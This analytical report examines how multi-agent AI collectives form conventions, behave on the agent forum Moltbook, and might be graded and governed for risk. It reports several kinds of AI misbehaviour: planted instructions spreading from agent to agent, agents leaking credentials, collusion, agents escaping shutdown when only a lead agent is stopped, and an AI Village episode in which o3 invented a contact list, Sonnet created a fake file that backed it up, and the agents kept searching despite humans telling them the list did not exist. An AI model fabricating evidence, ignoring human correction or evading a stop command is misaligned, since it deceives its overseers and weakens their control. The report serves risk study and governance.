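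Every population eventually agreed on one letter. Populations running on three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds, while those on the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents had an incentive to match their current partner but none to create a common convention.

The populations favoured some letters over others, even when new agents showed no significant preference. An agent running on Llama 3.1 without memory, choosing between Q and M, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By the third interaction, the rate was 56.3%. M then appeared in more successful interactions, which reinforced it.

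The bias came from how agents responded to failure. After two failed attempts, an agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would return to its first choice equally often in both cases.

Ashery and colleagues found the asymmetry by giving individual agents particular histories. One agent can therefore display it without a population, which qualifies the claim that the bias is purely collective. An evaluator who tests agents only with empty memories will miss it. In principle, an evaluator could predict the population's bias from how its members respond to every history and the rule for pairing them, but this requires far more information than the members' initial preferences. Ashery and colleagues reasonably conclude that developers should test groups as well as individuals.

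They also added committed agents, which always used the rival letter, to populations that had already agreed. If there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched. The number needed depended on the model and the letter:

- With Llama 3, as few as 2% of agents could overturn the weaker convention. That is one agent in 48.
- With Llama 2, overturning a convention could take 67%, which is no longer a minority.
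- With Llama 3.1, populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

The models aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 populations were larger and their agents remembered only three interactions. For humans, Ashery and colleagues cite laboratory evidence of a threshold of about 25%. Each population they tested consisted of copies of a single model from 2024 or earlier, paired at random, and the conventions were about meaningless letters.

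A convention is a property of the collective, since one agent can't have a convention by itself, but it doesn't make the collective more agentic than its members. The population that agrees on M is no more independent of humans than its members are, can't do more kinds of work and doesn't pursue a more complex goal. It tends towards M and resists a change to Q, which an assessor might describe as behaving as though it wanted M. But individual agents with the same histories also lean towards M, so this isn't a clear case of a goal that no member holds.

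Conventions could affect efficacy if they concerned something more important than letters. If thousands of purchasing agents settled on the same supplier, they could severely harm its competitors. The experiments with committed agents are relevant to autonomy because someone who controlled a few members might be able to redirect the rest. That person might not be the principal, so a population that is easy to steer can still be outside its principal's control.

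### The agents of Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals and has it follow a checklist from Moltbook's server. Within days of the site's opening, agents appeared to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on the site and found many of the large-scale statistical regularities seen in human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. But a population can have human-like statistics without its members influencing one another. For example, a few accounts could produce most of the activity even if nobody read what they wrote.

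Closer studies found little sustained conversation. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who return to their own threads | 8.6% | 30–40% of original posters on Reddit take part in their own threads |
| Interactions that the other party reciprocates | 3.3% | 22–60% |
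| Conversations in which no reply receives a reply | 85.6% | – |
| Comments with no argumentative connection to the post | 64.6% | – |

Moltbook's interface made deep threads hard to collect, so missing replies may account for some of this flatness. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 7,243 heavily discussed posts again to reduce the problem.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents changed in response to one another. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, identified the most and least popular, and measured whether its next ten posts moved closer in content to the popular ones. On average they didn't, and shuffling the popularity scores at random gave similar results. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect either. Between the 20 posts before a comment and the 20 after it, an agent's writing moved no closer to the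 post it had commented on than to random posts from the same day. The most influential accounts also changed from day to day, and when the researchers asked agents who was influential, their answers didn't agree.

Some evidence suggests otherwise. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work that found agents shifting their content towards patterns that attract upvotes, and other work reporting coordinated swarms. The average could be near zero even if a minority of agents adapt. Li and colleagues' tests would also miss changes that their measures of meaning and wording don't capture. Overall, the evidence still suggests that most agents were only weakly influenced, at least in the site's first weeks.

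Repetition and human involvement make the agents' apparent social life harder to interpret. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) cites a finding that about a third of messages duplicated viral templates, and reports that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments. To detect human prompting, Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap, assuming that an agent left alone follows its schedule. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1 and looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

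Timing is an imperfect guide to human influence, because an agent can post irregularly without human help. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a one-in-five chance of posting each time would score about 0.89, which is in the unclear group. Random skipping of this kind can't push the score above 1, but an owner switching off the agent's computer for long periods might. Timing showed no association with signs of human influence in the posts' content or in the owners' profiles.

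The main support for Li's method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents active in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that their owners were paying closer attention, but not that the owners wrote or prompted particular posts.

The contrast with the naming experiments probably comes more from the agents' situation than from the size of the population. Ashery and colleagues gave agents points for matching and a record of past interactions. Moltbook offers no comparable reward, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, so agents had little feedback to learn from. It is also unclear how much they remembered, since Li and colleagues list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the agents keep none between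 sessions. The agents that coordinated in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had related tasks and a shared record of their work.

Like the market, Moltbook has no overall task, so it has no clear autonomy level. But evidence that humans prompt its agents counts against treating it as a population that runs itself. So does its operator's influence, because one organisation could change the behaviour of a large population by editing the agents' checklist file. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. After a redesign of the checklist in March, daily posts fell by half.

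The lack of conversation is also weak evidence about efficacy. Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents publishing credentials, including keys to online services. A stranger could misuse such a key even if no other agent replied to the post.

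## Properties of collectives that single-system frameworks do not grade

One provider chooses every member of the coding team, whereas the agents on Moltbook have many different owners and more can join at any time. An assessor could score both collectives directly on every dimension without recording this difference, because the dimensions don't describe how a system's members relate to one another.

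### A test for new dimensions

A property of a collective needs separate treatment if it passes a test with two parts:

1. Two collectives could have the same level on every existing dimension and still differ in the property.
2. The difference would change how likely or how severe some harm is.

Coarse levels make this test too easy to pass. Suppose two teams are both at E.3, but one controls ten times as many customer accounts. The number of accounts satisfies both parts of the test, even though it is only a finer measure of efficacy. A property should therefore pass only if it would still matter if the existing scales had finer levels.

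A property that passes the test is worth reporting, but it may still not be a dimension of agenticness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, defines a risk factor as a condition of a deployment that makes failure more likely without being a failure itself. A risk factor can be present at any level of agenticness. Nine copies of one model are no more agentic than nine different models, but they are more likely to make the same mistake, so similarity is a risk factor.

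### Six candidates

| Property | Two collectives with the same profile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | Teams of 7 and 70 agents that produce the same software | Fails by itself |
| Density of interaction | A team whose members message only the lead agent, and one whose members all message one another | Passes |
| Similarity of members | A panel of nine copies and a panel of nine different models | Passes |
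| Speed | A team that changes a live service once a minute and one that changes it ten times a second | Passes |
| Openness of membership | A market with 100 approved agents and one that any agent can join | Passes |
| Whether anyone can stop the whole | A team whose off-switch reaches every member and one whose off-switch reaches only the lead agent | Passes |

A collective with more members can do more damage, but efficacy already covers that. A large network also gives little protection against an attack that spreads. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through up to a million agents, and the number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching 1,000 agents would take ten steps and reaching a million would take 20.

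**Density.** If the coding team's members exchange messages only with the lead agent, they use 12 of the 42 possible one-way links. A malicious instruction that reaches one worker can then reach another only through the lead agent, whereas with all 42 links it can spread directly. But the number of links can be misleading, because an instruction that reaches the lead agent first can spread to everyone in both cases. Extra links also give more members a chance to notice a mistake.

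**Speed.** If a person needs two minutes to notice a fault and stop a team of agents, a team that makes one change a minute will make two changes in that time, and a team that makes ten a second will make 1,200. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to Hammond and colleagues, later studies found that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. This gap isn't specific to collectives, because a single agent can also be fast, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already suggest adding speed to their efficacy matrix.

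**Openness.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook. An open collective is also vulnerable to a Sybil attack, which the paper describes as one agent posing as many. For example, a dishonest seller with 20 ratings that average 2 out of 5 could raise its average to 3.8 by registering 30 false buyers that each give it a 5. A closed market can prevent this by checking who owns each agent.

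**Stopping the whole collective.** The autonomy scale reflects how much a principal oversees a system's work, but not whether a command to stop would reach every member. If a lead agent has started other agents and the operator shuts down only the lead agent, the others may carry on. Even if the operator sends the command to all 100 agents in a collective, and each independently has a 99% chance of obeying it, the chance that all of them stop is only 37%. Gradient Institute's suggestions include having each agent pass the command on to the agents it started, and giving every agent a time limit so that any agents the command misses eventually stop.

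This last property comes closest to being a dimension of agenticness, because a system that nobody can stop is more independent of outside control. It may fit better as a refinement of autonomy than as a new dimension.

### When a panel's members make the same mistakes

The panel shows how much similarity can matter. Suppose each of its nine members answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. The majority is wrong when at least five members are. If *C*(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of nine and the errors are independent, the chance of this is

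Σ *C*(9, *k*) × 0.1*ᵏ* × 0.9⁹⁻*ᵏ*, for *k* from 5 to 9,

which is about 0.09%. If the members always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If errors are identical in a share *s* of cases and independent in the rest, the majority's error rate is

*s* × 10% + (1 − *s*) × 0.09%.

| Share of cases with identical errors | Majority's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 0.19% |
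| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

The panel has the same autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity in every row, but its error rate varies more than a hundredfold. Identical errors in one case out of 100 are enough to double the error rate.

In this model, *s* is also the correlation between any two members' errors, but that correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose instead that a fifth of the questions are hard, and that each member independently gets 40% of the hard questions and 2.5% of the others wrong. Each member's overall error rate is still 10%, the correlation between two members' errors is 0.25, and the majority is wrong 5.3% of the time. The shared-error model with *s* = 0.25 has the same correlation, but its majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the panel as a whole fails, as well as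 comparing its members in pairs.

Different models also seem to share many errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (a different paper from the comparison of agent teams). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If the questions had four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

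The 60% figure can't replace *s* in the formula, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. The figure is more informative about questions with several possible answers. Five members who give the same wrong answer outvote the other four, but if their wrong answers all differ, they can't form a majority, so a human can see that the panel is divided.

Using different models may therefore help less than hoped, and it doesn't prevent errors from spreading between members. Gradient Institute describes an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although humans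 repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The error spread through the file, so the agents didn't need to share blind spots to make the same mistake.

### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which interacting agents fail:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different countries' rules about which way to move for an emergency vehicle. The copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.
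- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of language models shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived only 54% of the time.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Gradient Institute cites the same research for a rise of roughly 36% in markets with two or three. These algorithms weren't language models.

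Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, but greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse.

An assessor can't grade a failure mode in advance, because it is an outcome, but can record how the members' goals relate. Single-system frameworks don't grade this relationship, so two markets might have the same profile even if a single owner has all the agents in one and rivals own the agents in the other.

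The driving experiment also shows that similarity can be useful, since drivers benefit from following the same rules. A scale that always counted more similarity as more risk would suit the panel, which benefits when its members make different mistakes, but it would be wrong for the drivers.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can lead to any of the three failure modes.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example | Result |
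|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some members know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders | Passes |
| Network effects | The links between members change how the whole behaves | A model rewrote news articles eight times in a row, and the share of questions it could answer correctly from them fell from about 96% to under 60% | Passes |
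| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favours some behaviours | Over successive generations, groups of Claude agents kept cooperating while groups of GPT-4 agents cooperated less | Passes |
| Destabilising dynamics | Members react to one another in ways that feed back | Two pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook | Passes |
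| Commitment and trust | Members can't make believable promises, or bind themselves to harmful ones | The Soviet Union built an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated | Passes |
| Emergent agency | The collective has goals or capabilities that no member has | Several narrow tools together design dangerous chemicals | Fails |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new threats and weaknesses | A malicious text prompt makes each agent that reads it forward it to others | Passes |

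Single-system frameworks already cover emergent agency, because scoring a collective directly counts its own goals and capabilities. They do not grade selection pressures, which can give two collectives with the same profile today different profiles next year. An assessor should therefore regrade the collective under stronger pressure sooner.

The six factors that pass don't need six new scales. Hammond and colleagues note that the categories overlap, and several depend on the simpler properties above. For instance, how far a malicious prompt spreads depends on the density of links and on who can join. The simpler properties are also easier to assess, because an operator can often count members and planned links from a design but may have to run the system to find a feedback loop.

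### The Australian framework

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Failures in each tier can also occur in the tiers below it in this table.

| Tier | Example | New failures | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Coding agents that work on a firm's private code | Misunderstood messages; errors and private data that spread between agents | The organisation |
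| Federated governance: several organisations accept common rules | A buyer's agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, exhausted shared resources, unstable markets | Each organisation for its own agents; the parties to the common agreement; whoever runs the shared infrastructure |
| Open environments: no central authority | An agent that meets unknown agents on the internet | False identities and manipulated reputation systems | Each organisation for its own agents; groups that adopt voluntary standards; whoever runs public infrastructure |

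The framework distinguishes controls that prevent a failure from controls that limit its damage. Other controls test whether the first two kinds work, or provide what they rely on, such as logs and agent identities.

One of its examples shows why it matters who can apply a control. A company allows its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during a negotiation that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The company could have prevented this by making the agent recheck the limit before closing the deal. A cooling-off period would have let the company cancel the purchase, but only the marketplace can provide one.

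Collusion is harder to control in this way because the organisations whose agents collude usually profit from it. Gradient Institute therefore suggests that the common agreement require every participant to monitor its agents and share the results. The marketplace could then look for matching price rises across sellers and suspend those sellers' agents.

Investigating a failure also becomes harder when agents belong to different organisations. A single organisation can log everything its agents do, but the participants in a federated system have to combine their separate logs. To do that, they need shared agent identities and records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

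The tier itself passes the test for a new property. If seven companies each supplied one member of the coding team, the team's profile could stay the same, but no company could inspect or redesign the whole team. A deployment can also change tier without its operator doing anything. For example, a firm might build a service agent for human customers, and a customer might send an agent instead.

The framework covers a selection of risks and controls, and each organisation decides which controls its use requires. Some of the evidence for the later tiers comes from simulations and older pricing algorithms. Gradient Institute's conversations with companies in mid-2026 suggested that few organisations deliberately connect their agents, apart from coding tools that start their own helpers. Much of the advice therefore concerns systems that most companies don't yet run. But the agents in the July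 2026 attack on Hugging Face connected themselves, which is a reason to prepare for such systems anyway.

### Risks to society as a whole

A company could apply every control available to it and still contribute to harm on a much larger scale. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) study this kind of harm in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, where they call a risk systemic if it could affect a large part of society. Systemic harms can be sudden, such as a blackout after a mistake in an AI-run power grid, or gradual, such as growing political polarisation on social media.

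Two scenarios illustrate harmful patterns that could emerge when AI agents interact. In an electricity grid, trading agents might follow one another and destabilise the market, collude without communicating, produce chaotic prices, or develop their own means of communication. In a social welfare system, interacting agents might in effect start giving people social scores, even though nobody intended to build a scoring system.

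This approach complements the Australian framework, which starts with a deployment and is used to work out who can control it. Gradient Institute covers only agents built on language models, while Darius and colleagues also include people, organisations and simple programs such as heating controllers. They regard the work of Hammond and colleagues as the closest to their own, but focus more on consequences for society. Their scenarios can show how a harm might arise but not how likely it is.

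Their pattern of chaotic prices involves different kinds of agents, so replacing identical agents with varied ones could remove one risk and introduce another. They also argue that systemic risk depends on the domain. The same agents with the same links could cause a blackout in a power grid but only an inconvenience in a booking service. Efficacy already reflects most of this difference, so systemic risk doesn't need its own dimension.

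### Whether a profile can hold more dimensions

Every new dimension makes profiles harder to use. Four dimensions with six levels each allow 1,296 profiles, and ten would allow about 60 million. Fewer pairs of profiles could also be ranked, because one profile ranks above another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If levels were random and independent, an assessor could rank about 23% of pairs of different profiles with four dimensions, but fewer than 1% with ten. Real levels tend to rise together, so the loss would be smaller, but each added dimension could still make some pairs impossible to rank.

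An assessor can avoid most of this cost by reporting the extra properties beside the profile. The record for the three running examples might look like this:

| | Coding team | Panel | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members and links | 7 agents; 12 links, all through the lead agent | 9 agents; no direct links | 100 agents; linked through trades and prices |
| Models | Two, with a separate one for the reviewer | One | Unknown |
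| Time between actions | About a minute | One answer per question | Less than a second |
| Who can add a member | The provider | The operator | Any owner who registers |
| Who can stop the whole | The provider | The operator | The exchange, by suspending trade |

These entries are more informative than ranks. A reader can compare the time between actions with the time a person needs to intervene, but couldn't do so from a speed level of 4. Recording similarity without ranking it also avoids implying that it is good or bad in itself.

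Model cards, a common form of documentation, describe how a developer made a single model, how well it performs and what it is for. Hammond and colleagues suggest also using ecosystem graphs, which map how models, data and products depend on one another, and reward reports for systems that continue to learn after release.

People may ignore a record beside the profile if a law refers only to levels. Lawmakers could instead use the levels to decide which collectives have a duty and the other properties to specify what the duty is. For example, a law could require anyone who operates a collective at A.4 or above to show, in a test on the assembled system, that they can stop every member within a set time.
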